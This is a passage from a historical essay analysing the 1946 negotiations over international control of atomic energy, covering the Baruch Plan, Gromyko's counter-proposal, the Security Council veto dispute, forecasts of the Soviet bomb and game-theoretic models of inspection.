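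The consultants also left open which countries would get plants. If the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had received one each, the wartime atomic partners would have had three plants to the Soviet Union's one. An even split between the two sides would have meant building more bomb-capable plants on Soviet soil, which Washington was unlikely to welcome. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) quotes the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis as saying that controlling uranium caused little controversy in the United States, but giving up the stockpile and sharing secrets with the Soviets did.

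### Buying up the uranium

While these plans were taking shape, the American and British governments were secretly trying to corner the world's high-grade uranium. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up a joint purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust, with Groves in charge. That September the Belgian government gave the two countries first claim on uranium from the Belgian Congo. The Congo's Shinkolobwe mine produced the richest ore in the world, typically 65 percent uranium. Summerscales reports that officials removed the mine from maps to keep its existence secret. After the war the United States kept control of the ore partly to deny it to the Soviet Union.

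This was an input control, imposed without Soviet consent while the United States was preparing to propose common ownership of the same material. It was also a hedge, because the Americans and the British would have the ore if the talks failed and something substantial to hand over if they succeeded. Bush and Conant had already warned in September 1944 that the United States could not monopolise raw materials in the long run.

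The purchases could have made the first stage of the Acheson-Lilienthal plan more balanced, because the Americans and the British would have surrendered their claims to the Congo's ore when the Soviets surrendered their deposits. But Barnard and colleagues allowed for a charter that limited how freely the Authority could change which countries held the raw materials in the early period. Under such a charter, the Soviet Union might have had to reveal its deposits while Congolese ore continued to supply American plants.

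Both the purchases and the Authority depended on good ore being scarce. The Soviet Union had access to the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia, and by the 1950s uranium had proved much more common than the planners of 1946 believed. The consultants had hoped their system would remain valid for a decade or two, but Summerscales judges that the new discoveries made control of the mines unworkable within about ten years.

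## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet counter-proposal, June to December 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, and on 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a counter-proposal. Either plan, carried out in full, would have left no country with atomic bombs. Baruch wanted a working control system before the bombs were disposed of, while Gromyko wanted all bombs destroyed within three months and a control system set up afterwards. Neither government had moved far from its position when the Commission voted at the end of December.

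The dispute went back to a trade at the Moscow meeting of December 1945. The Americans wanted the Commission to work in stages, and the United Nations (1946) resolution that founded it required each stage to build confidence before the next began. In exchange, according to Wu, the Americans agreed that the Commission would answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch kept the stages but asked the Soviet Union to give up part of its veto.

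### Baruch's terms

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. He kept the March report's central proposal, an Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license the rest. His main changes concerned punishment and mining. He also specified when the United States would stop making bombs, which Acheson's committee had left open.

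In his speech, Baruch listed five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. He left the penalties to the negotiators, but Zaidi and Dafoe read his demand for swift and sure punishment as including possible atomic attack. Baruch wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over these punishments and keep it for everything else.

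This reversed American policy. During the drafting of the Charter, as Wu recounts, American officials had supported the veto because they would not let other countries order American forces into a war. Acheson's committee and its consultants thought penalties were unworkable in the political conditions of 1946 and unanimously opposed adding them to the atomic plan. Baruch's team replied that without penalties the plan would only give warning. Lilienthal conceded this but argued that nobody could have absolute security. Truman sided with Baruch. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Liminal 1946* (2013), Oppenheimer was among those who deeply resented the changes and thought they would make the plan fail.

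The March report proposed that the Authority run every uranium mine. Mining executives told Baruch that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. His colleague John Hancock argued that no country would give up mines where uranium was a by-product of something more valuable. Baruch therefore asked only for "dominion" over the ores, with the form of control varying from one deposit to another. A later American memorandum explained that national and private companies could keep mining, but the Authority would own all the uranium and thorium they produced.

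This made the plan more favorable to business but harder to police. A mine outside the Authority's control would no longer have been a violation in itself, so inspectors would have had to check that each company handed over everything it mined. Acheson warned Hancock that the Russians would not accept a plan that relied mainly on inspection. But they liked international ownership no better, and Gromyko later called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

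One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, since Baruch held that nobody could plan production fairly until everyone knew where the ore was. American disclosures would follow much the same order as in the March report. The charter would set either the stages or the means of moving from one to the next.

Under the plan Baruch presented in June, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the parties had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. *The Manhattan Project* describes the plan as reducing the American arsenal as each stage of control took effect, which is more generous than Baruch's offer. He promised to hand over control of atomic activities in stages, but the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working.

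### Gromyko's terms

Gromyko's draft convention was much shorter, with eight articles, all printed in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov 1986). The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to ban their production and storage, and to destroy all finished and unfinished ones within three months of the convention taking effect. Any violation would be a grave crime against humanity, and each country would have six months to pass laws that severely punished violators. The convention would last indefinitely, with no withdrawal clause, and would bind even countries that had not joined.

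The convention would take effect only after the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it. The Soviet Union therefore kept its veto at every point, but so did the United States, which could have blocked the convention by not ratifying it.

The draft did not mention inspection. In a second paper, Gromyko proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other to study how to make countries comply, including by sanctions. He did not explain how the system would work, and a historian whom Wu quotes calls the Soviet statements on this point "deliberately vague". The Soviet Union did not propose an international inspectorate until June 1947, a year later. Even then, it offered periodic visits to atomic plants and special inspections for suspected violations, but no international ownership.

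The draft also banned weapons without banning the means of making them. Countries could keep their uranium mines, separation plants, reactors and, going by the text, any plutonium or uranium-235 not yet put into a bomb. The draft did not specify what should happen to the explosive material from destroyed bombs. When the Commission discussed this in 1947, its members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

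Gromyko gave different accounts of who would punish violators. In late July, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he defended the principle that nations should punish offenders within their own borders. A few days later, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he complained that others had misread the plan, which also assumed that the Security Council could impose sanctions. The two accounts are compatible, because national courts could try individuals while the Council dealt with governments. But with the veto in place, the Council could not have acted against the Soviet Union or the United States, the two countries most likely to have a bomb programme to hide.

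### What each side would hold after each step

The table compares the two countries after each step. Baruch left the details of the stages to the charter, so the first three rows follow the order in the March report. Every row assumes that both countries have complied up to that point. The times needed to build a bomb after seizing a plant come from Baruch, but how quickly the United States could rebuild under the Soviet plan is an inference from what the draft let countries keep.

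| Step completed | What the United States has learned | What it owns and can do | What the Soviet Union has learned | What it owns and can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch: survey of ores | Where the Soviet deposits are | Bombs and plants; can use its bombs and make more | More atomic science, and where other countries' deposits are | Its own laboratories, but no bombs |
| Baruch: Authority controls ores and plants | Also what the Authority's staff see on Soviet territory | Bombs but no plants; can use its bombs or seize plants on its soil | Also how to produce bomb material | No bombs; can seize any plant on its soil and have a bomb in about 12 months |
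| Baruch: control works, bombs disposed of | Little more | No bombs; can seize a plant and rebuild quickly from experience | Also what its nationals at the Authority learn about explosives | No bombs; can seize a plant and have a bomb in 12 months or less |
| Gromyko: bombs destroyed after three months | Nothing about the Soviet programme | Plants and bomb material; can make new bombs within months | Only that Washington says its bombs are gone | Its own laboratories and ores; can continue towards a first bomb in secret |
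| Gromyko: later agreement on control, if there is one | Whatever the inspectors find | The same, with more risk of discovery | Whatever the inspectors find | The same, with more risk of discovery |

The first row shows the "hidden U.S. veto" that Zaidi and Dafoe see in Baruch's plan. The United States would have given mostly basic science, which it expected others to work out anyway, in exchange for knowledge of Soviet uranium. It could then have stopped at that point with its arsenal intact. The Soviet Union could also have left, but the Americans would still have known where its mines were.

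Zaidi and Dafoe slightly overstate the case in saying that the United States would not have reciprocated at this stage. The survey covered every country, so the United States and Britain would have had to reveal the ore they had been secretly buying up since 1944. But the information was worth more to the United States, because it had atomic bombs and could target the mines that the survey located.

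Washington could have stopped carrying out the plan in several ways. It could have declared that the control system was not yet adequate, since Baruch set no test of adequacy. Congress could also have refused its approval. Baruch had promised the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without the consent of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act, passed in July 1946, forbade sharing information about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A ratified treaty would have overridden the act, but ratification also depended on Congress.

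American planners had intended the plan to proceed in stages. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of whether other countries would keep their word, and thought further progress would be impossible if they did not. He also warned that an unrelated dispute might wreck the scheme, which was another reason for the United States to keep its lead during the transition.

The American advantage would have shrunk once the Authority took over the plants. By then the United States would have shared the production know-how that was hardest for others to obtain, and the Authority would have started to build plants in other countries. Washington's best time to stop carrying out the plan would therefore have been after the survey and before the handover.

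Gromyko's sequence put the United States at risk instead. Once the American bombs were gone, the Soviet Union could have dragged out the talks on inspection while it worked on its own bomb. According to Wu, the Soviet side acknowledged that nothing guaranteed that a second agreement would follow the first.

The reversal was only partial, because the United States would have kept its plants, its bomb material and the people who had built the bombs. It could have rebuilt a small arsenal long before the Soviet Union tested its first weapon. Without inspectors, Moscow could not have checked that the Americans had destroyed all their bombs. The Soviet plan would have removed the American arsenal but left most of the American lead in breakout time. Whether that was a good exchange for Moscow depended on how close its own programme was to success.

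### Wallace's two cards and the charge of monopoly

Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce and a former vice-president, made the best-known case against the order of steps in Baruch's plan in a letter to Truman in July 1946. In Wallace's view, the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its progress in atomic research and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace argued that it was asking the Soviet Union to give up both advantages at once, after which it would decide whether to continue. He wanted an agreement that committed the United States to disclose its information and destroy its bombs at a fixed time, or in return for specified actions by others. The letter became public in September, and Truman forced him out of the cabinet the same month.

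Wallace overstated how much discretion Baruch had claimed, since Baruch had said the charter would settle the stages or the means of moving between them. But Baruch had offered no dates or measurable conditions. The American memoranda that followed added little, and one just repeated that the charter should specify when countries would have to give up their weapons. Wallace's remedy would have narrowed the hidden veto, because a missed deadline would have been a visible breach, and it would not have required the United States to disarm first.

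The Soviet objection was more immediate. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, attacked the United States for continuing to make bombs while it talked about abolishing them. In late July, shortly after two American test explosions at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, Gromyko asked the Commission why anyone should stockpile atomic weapons if all its members agreed that atomic energy was only for peaceful use. The complaint was reasonable, since the American arsenal grew every month that negotiations continued. It also applied to the Soviet Union's own research, which was secret.

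Some Americans wondered whether a halt in production would persuade the Russians to accept inspection. In October a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that a halt would not persuade them, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. One conversation is weak evidence for that conclusion, and Washington never tested it.

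On 29 October, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned Baruch's plan in the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that others might answer American bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that he was also looking for a better position on inspection. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, the physicist who expected the control agency to be American in practice, had written to Molotov on 12 October that the Soviet delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviets on this point and proposed calling for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.

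In July the Soviet Union dismissed the importance of inspection as greatly exaggerated, but within five months of Gromyko's first proposal it had accepted inspection in principle. It wanted the inspectors to be under the Security Council, however, so the argument returned to the veto.

Skobeltsyn had good reason to expect that the Authority would in effect be an American agency. The United States had supplied most of the technical information the Commission relied on, and most UN members were closer to Washington than to Moscow. If the Authority decided by majority vote, the majority would usually have leaned American, however neutral its charter. The Americans answered that the Authority could not protect anyone if a single government could block its decisions.

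### The argument over the veto

Baruch defended his position by saying that there would be no time to argue. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants could make a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. If its government could then block the Security Council, the other countries would lose the time the plan was supposed to give them. His delegation also argued that a veto-free treaty would not violate the Charter, because each country would give up the veto voluntarily. When the Soviet side appealed to national sovereignty, Baruch replied in an October speech that every treaty involves some loss of sovereignty and that countries accept the loss for their common benefit.

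Gromyko answered that the permanent members had to act unanimously on all questions of peace and security, and that undermining this rule might be fatal. He also had practical reasons to defend the veto. The Soviet Union was the country most likely to be outvoted, and the punishment for an atomic violation might be war. Without a veto, it would be authorising a body dominated by its rivals to order an attack on it.

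In practice the veto would have mattered less than either side's rhetoric suggested. Zaidi and Dafoe consider it probably strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Wallace had similarly argued that other countries would be free to act against a violator whatever the Security Council did. Baruch's own delegation partly conceded this in its third memorandum. It cited Article 51 of the Charter, which allows countries to defend themselves against an armed attack without a Council vote, and suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some preparations for one.

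Baruch gained little by insisting on removing the veto that Article 51 could not have given him, and his demand gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on early American arms control negotiations, thought it allowed the Soviets to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend a rule the great powers had agreed on in 1945 and spend less time explaining why they objected to inspectors. But the demand had some value at home, where members of the Senate's atomic energy committee seemed to welcome the plan when Baruch briefed them.

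### Soviet armies and American bombs

The Americans also resisted disarming first because they relied on the bomb to offset Soviet conventional forces in Europe. The US Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and by the end of June it had about 1.4 million left. During the drafting of the March report, Vannevar Bush had argued that the Soviet Union, which had kept its large armies, would be militarily superior if the United States gave up its atomic monopoly in a single step.

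Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. In his October speech, Baruch asked why America alone should disarm for the sake of good will, and said any sacrifice should be equal. But only the United States had atomic bombs, so an equal exchange would have had to include some other Soviet sacrifice, such as troops in Europe, which the atomic plan did not cover. Baruch had wanted to propose disarmament for all weapons, but Byrnes told him to stick to atomic energy.

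The American stockpile was still tiny in 1946, as Nuclear Secrecy Blog notes, and its size was secret, so the bomb was probably a weaker counterweight to the Soviet armies than most people assumed. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs within three months but did not address the Soviet forces they were meant to offset. Molotov's proposals that autumn did link atomic weapons with a general reduction of armaments, and a General Assembly committee unanimously adopted a resolution on the subject in December. The resolution called on the Security Council to speed up its work but did not settle what each country would cut.

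### The vote of December 1946

On 5 December Baruch submitted the conclusions and recommendations he wanted in the Commission's report. Gromyko sent the text to Moscow (*Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, 1946). Baruch's text called for a single treaty that would ban atomic weapons, dispose of existing bombs and create the control system. Inspectors would have unhindered access, and the permanent members would agree not to use the veto to protect a violator. The Commission would supervise the transition and decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin.

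That last clause partly answered Wallace, because it took the formal decision about stages out of American hands. It was less reassuring to the Soviet Union, because the decision would pass to a body in which the United States could expect a large majority and the Soviet Union would have no veto to hold up a stage or to protest that the Americans were stalling.

Ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Accounts disagree about where and when this happened. Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, but 12 members took part and the Council had only 11. The Commission had 12, because it also included Canada, and Wu, the Wilson Center and the Department of Energy place the vote there. The Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, while an American government chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation, gives 30 December. The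 Commission most likely voted on the 30th and sent its report the next day, since the UN Security Council record lists a letter of 31 December passing the report to the Council.

The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Baruch's text did contain a prohibition, so the real objection was to its timing. On the morning of the vote, Gromyko again demanded an early convention against atomic weapons, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The adopted report instead put the ban inside the larger control treaty.

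The Soviet abstention in the Commission did not block the plan, but it showed that the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote and left the Security Council debate to the regular American representative. In March 1947 the Council sent the question back to the Commission for a second report. The Soviet Union did not have to use its veto until the summer of 1948, when it blocked a resolution approving the Commission's work.

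## Why the 1946 negotiations failed

The deadlock outlasted the December 1946 vote by more than two years. Historians and participants have blamed it on American terms that protected the monopoly, a decision by Stalin to build a bomb whatever the terms, American overconfidence, Soviet secrecy, and the general collapse of relations. All of these could be true at once, so evidence for one doesn't count against the others. A better test of each explanation is what would have happened differently if it had been decisive.

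### The last offers, 1947 to 1949

After 1946 the Soviet position moved further than the American one. In June 1947 the Soviet Union added periodic inspections to its position, and in the autumn of 1948 Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, told the UN General Assembly that his government would accept a ban and a control system that took effect at the same time.

Vyshinsky's offer did not settle whether the United States had to destroy its bombs when the control treaty came into force or only once inspectors were at work. It seemed to be a compromise on the order of steps, but the timing mattered because a ban can take effect overnight, while a control system needs years of surveys, hiring and construction. If the United States had to destroy its bombs immediately, it would disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, but if it could wait for the inspectors, the Soviet Union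 would be conceding Baruch's main point.

Vyshinsky also attacked the majority's plan as an American-dominated "trust", repeating the complaint that the United States could always win a majority vote. He was right about the votes, but the agency would have taken over American plants along with everyone else's, which weakens the charge that it was an American trust. He further accused the Americans of insisting on inspection until the Soviet Union offered it, and then deciding that inspection was useless without international ownership. In fact the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had rejected inspection as the main safeguard in March 1946, before any Soviet offer. The accusation was still easy to believe, since American delegates had spent the autumn of 1946 criticising the Soviet Union over inspection.

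Moscow's instructions left its delegates little room to bargain. In a draft directive from November 1948, published by the Wilson Center, Soviet officials argued that proposed quotas on atomic production were useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The UN Atomic Energy Commission suspended its work in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb a month later.

### Did the American terms decide it?

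The Soviet Union kept refusing international ownership of atomic plants after the American monopoly ended in August 1949, and in 1955 it rejected President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal that the two countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. This suggests that the monopoly was not the decisive obstacle, and that a fairer order of stages would not have been enough. The comparison is imperfect, because the United States still had a much larger arsenal, and a government that has just built a bomb has more to lose by giving it up.

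The United States never made a generous offer during its nuclear monopoly, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered one.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor in 1946, so Stalin was not as close to having his own bomb as Williams (2005) argues in *The Quick and the Dead*. Williams also argues that Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage even briefly. The Soviet Union's distance from a bomb made the American terms more threatening, since a plan that stalled after its first stages would have left the country with nothing to fall back on.

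### What Stalin had decided

Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The historian David Holloway, in his introduction to cables from Stalin's papers for the Wilson Center, adds that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly. It therefore made sense for him to criticise Baruch's plan and present a coherent alternative, whether or not he thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

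Zaidi and Dafoe draw on work by Campbell Craig, Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok to argue that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. In their account, he did not seem to fear an arms race, because he expected either to catch up or to compensate with conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign missions into the country and understood "scientific exchange" as a way to get information from the Americans.

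As Holloway summarises them, the cables between Stalin and Molotov are mostly about wording and votes, which suggests that the two men were managing a debate more than designing a control system. On 28 October 1946, the day before Molotov condemned the Baruch Plan at the UN, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. When Molotov proposed adding inspection to the Soviet position, Stalin commented only that atomic inspection should be separate from inspection of other arms, because atomic inspection would be permanent and the other temporary. In December he advised Molotov against adding amendments to an American draft because he expected them to fail.

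Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. He added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The first claim implies that the American terms did not matter, but the second suggests that Stalin's refusal may have depended on what he expected Truman to do. Gromyko's account may also be unreliable, because he gave it so long afterward and had spent 1946 publicly defending the Soviet position.

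Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb does not prove that he would have refused every deal. The United States also kept making bombs while it negotiated, and a government that sincerely wants abolition may still want them in case the talks fail. His decision to build the bomb was the sole cause of the failure only if he would have rejected even an American offer to disarm on a fixed date under neutral inspectors. He probably would have, but the United States never made such an offer.

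### Four years or twenty

Most American forecasts predicted too late a date for the Soviet bomb, some by many years. The table compares four of them with the date of the actual test, 29 August 1949.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | When the test came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Possible within four years, by September 1948 | 11 months later than that |
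| Groves | From November 1945 | Usually 20 years, so about 1965 | About 16 years earlier |
| "Pincher" war plan | 1946 | Monopoly to last most probably until 1956 | About seven years earlier |
| American intelligence | July 1948 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest | About four years before the first date and ten months before the second |

Bush and Conant's four-year estimate was the closest. The Soviet Union built a bomb almost exactly four years after Stalin's crash programme began, though it had help from spies inside the Manhattan Project.

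Groves based his forecast partly on the uranium supply. In December 1945 he claimed that the joint American-British purchasing trust controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output, and he thought the Soviet Union could not use its own low-grade ores without a revolution in extraction techniques. He did not share this reasoning because he regarded the purchases as a state secret. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing against him effectively. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how he won arguments by pointing out what his opponents did not know.

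He also thought little of Soviet industry, and in a 1948 magazine article he compared it to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. But the Soviet Union could afford the project. Its economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a rough calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman.

Genuine intelligence sometimes made forecasts of the first Soviet bomb worse. In Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, American analysts reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947, and they judged mid-1953 the most probable date for the bomb. A memo published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, cites definite proof that the Soviets were starting large-scale production of heavy water.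 The memo gives mid-1951 as the earliest they could have enough plutonium for a bomb if they used only heavy-water reactors, but their first production reactor used graphite.

*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) records that analysts repeated the mid-1953 estimate for a Soviet bomb on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, other analysts repeated it after the test, three days before Truman announced that the test had occurred. The public, by contrast, overestimated Soviet progress. In an October 1947 poll, about 60 percent of Americans thought Russia was already making atomic bombs in quantity.

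A country that overestimates its technological lead will offer less for an agreement. Suppose a treaty would end its monopoly three years after signing. A government that expects the monopoly to last four years expects to lose one year by signing, while one that expects it to last 20 years expects to lose 17. The second government also sees less benefit in the treaty, because the arms race it would prevent seems 20 years away. The Soviet test came three years and two months after Baruch presented his plan, so completing the plan in three years would have shortened the US monopoly by about two months. Baruch did not see the trade-off this way, and Williams quotes him as saying that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it".

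If overconfidence had been decisive, the officials who expected a short monopoly would have pressed for generous terms, and the government would have made a better offer once the monopoly ended. The first prediction is only partly right. Bush wanted to share scientific information early, but his plan of November 1945 still left the bombs until last. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking Frederick Osborn, Baruch's successor, to withdraw from the talks.

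The second prediction is wrong. After the Soviet test, the United States developed the hydrogen bomb, and NSC 68, an interagency report of April 1950, called for massive military spending. Many officials had expected that building more and better weapons would keep the United States ahead even after the Soviet Union had a bomb, so a correct forecast would not have ended their confidence in the American lead. Overconfidence helps to explain why Washington offered so little, but it is not evidence that Moscow would have accepted a more generous offer.

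### When inspection helps an attacker

A government may refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply, because what they see might help an enemy attack it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models this problem formally. In the model, two states are dividing something that both want. One, here called the follower, may arm. The other, the leader, wants to prevent this and can respond by attacking or by building up its own arms.

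In each round, the leader either takes one of these actions or offers the follower a share of what they are disputing. The follower decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to work on new weapons in secret. The leader may discover this work before the next round, and is more likely to if inspectors are present. Without a deal, the follower arms because a stronger state gets better offers, and the leader either tolerates this or responds. Arming and conflict waste resources, so a deal could leave both better off.

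The deal first has to deter cheating. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the follower complies if

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, *k* is its cost, and *G* is what the new weapons are worth to the follower compared with getting caught and punished. *S* is the value the deal saves, and *τ* is the chance that the leader detects work that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the most the leader can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

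Suppose that conflict would waste 20 units, and that a year of secret work costs 2 units and has a one in ten chance of producing weapons worth 100. Cheating for a year is then worth 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8 units. To deter it, the chance that a cheater loses the 20 units must be at least 40 percent. If inspectors reveal nothing except cheating, they need to catch one in three unsuccessful attempts.

However, inspectors usually do reveal more, and the leader must not be tempted to use what they learn. The follower could always expel the inspectors and start arming, so the deal must leave it at least 8 units better off than conflict would. The leader can then keep at most 12 of the 20 units saved by avoiding conflict. If the inspectors' findings raise the value of an attack to the leader by more than 12 units, the leader will prefer to attack, and a follower that foresees this will not admit the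 inspectors.

Now suppose the weapons are worth 200. The inspectors must catch 89 percent of unsuccessful attempts, and what they learn must be worth no more than 2 units to an attacker. More valuable weapons make closer inspection necessary but also harder to accept. If inspection good enough to deter cheating always reveals too much, the two sides cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

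Coe and Vaynman do not test their model on the 1946 negotiations, but Zaidi and Dafoe apply it to them. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have satisfied Washington without seeming an existential threat to Moscow. A survey of Soviet uranium mines would have given the American air force a list of targets. The Soviet atomic sites were also among the most secret places in a very secretive country, and Lavrentii Beria, the longtime head of the secret police, ran the programme. In principle, a neutral inspector could have avoided exposing these secrets by reporting only whether each side was complying, but Moscow did not trust the Atomic Development Authority to do this. A later case in Iraq suggests that such suspicion can be reasonable. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams there in the 1990s, while the United States was trying to help Saddam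 Hussein's opponents overthrow him.

If secrecy was decisive, Moscow would have preferred a ban with little inspection and kept refusing intrusive inspection after it had the bomb, and it did both. Less revealing inspections should also make agreement easier, as they did for the 1987 treaty eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles. Early in those talks the Americans demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty used narrower inspections, and a sensor at a missile factory could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of others. The Soviet leadership had also concluded by then that its generals were mostly hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence. In 1946 the Americans wanted to find mines and plants whose locations they didn't know, which a sensor at a factory gate could not have done.

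The technology itself was only part of the difficulty. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by two properties. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how much inspection a treaty needs. The other is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology, which matters because inspecting a widely used technology exposes more secrets. The table gives the paper's main examples.

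| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Aircraft and warships: inspection is risky, but limited monitoring can be enough |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Nuclear technology: needs close inspection, which states can often accept | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

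The consultants of March 1946 had run into the first problem when they considered power reactors. But nuclear technology has few uses outside its own industry, and in later decades many countries let inspectors into their nuclear plants. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately left politics out of their scheme, so it cannot explain why the Soviet Union refused in 1946. It does suggest that the refusal had more to do with the Soviet Union and the circumstances of the time than with nuclear technology.

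### Worsening relations and threats of war

By the time Baruch presented his plan, the United States and the Soviet Union had quarrelled over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. In February 1946 the press reported on Soviet atomic spies, and the diplomat George Kennan argued against cooperation in his "Long Telegram". Zaidi and Dafoe find that Truman lost interest in international control by the middle of the year because he was convinced that concessions would not work against an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. By their account, his government then negotiated only for propaganda. There is less evidence about the Soviet side, though Truman's cancellation of wartime aid may have hardened attitudes there.

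Worsening relations probably ended whatever American willingness there was to compromise, but better relations would not have solved the problem of inspection. Prospects were poor even while the alliance held. Roosevelt and Churchill refused even to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb in September 1944, and Stalin launched his crash programme before most of the crises of 1946. Hostile governments have also made arms agreements, as the two superpowers did in 1972 and 1987.

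Some people in the United States and Britain wanted to impose control by force. The military analyst George Fielding Eliot proposed in 1949 that Washington give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its atomic facilities. Generals including Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One listener recalled Russell arguing in a speech that only an American nuclear attack, before the Soviet Union had the bomb, could prevent a far worse war later. Zaidi and Dafoe explain that the United States held back because the American public was tired of war, planners did not know where the targets were, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the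 end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Overconfidence probably helped prevent an attack too, since officials who expected a long monopoly saw no urgent need for one. The calls for force also gave Moscow a reason to keep its mines and plants hidden.

### What might have produced an agreement

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that the talks would have failed even without some of its causes. They argue that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. They think an agreement would have required a radically different situation, and they suggest five. The Soviet Union might have settled for junior status. The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, or equal conventional and nuclear forces. Their leaders might have worried far more about a nuclear arms race. The United States might have stopped the Soviet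 nuclear programme by force or coercion.

Stalin's death could have brought about the first of these. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives the idea some general support. According to New Books Network, it argues that leadership changes and other domestic uncertainty can make arms control possible. But new Soviet leaders would still have faced the American bomb, and they might have wanted their own just as much.

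Equal forces would have changed the terms most. With two similar arsenals, both sides could have dismantled bombs at the same pace, and neither would have had to trust the other with a monopoly during the transition. Later negotiations offer some support for this. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze of their strategic weapons in 1964, when the United States had far more long-range missiles, but signed a first agreement to limit them in 1972, when the gap was much smaller. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspectors. Both changes happened between the two negotiations, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more, but in 1946 the two countries had neither equal forces nor satellites.

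There is a strong case that the Baruch Plan was bound to fail, because it required the Soviet Union to admit a powerful foreign agency while the Americans still had their bombs. The case is weaker for a more modest agreement, such as the joint halt to bomb-making that Stimson suggested in September 1945, which would have required far less intrusion at the start. Stalin might well have refused that too, or accepted it and cheated, but the United States never formally offered it.

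## Unequal agreements that states accepted: the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Intelsat

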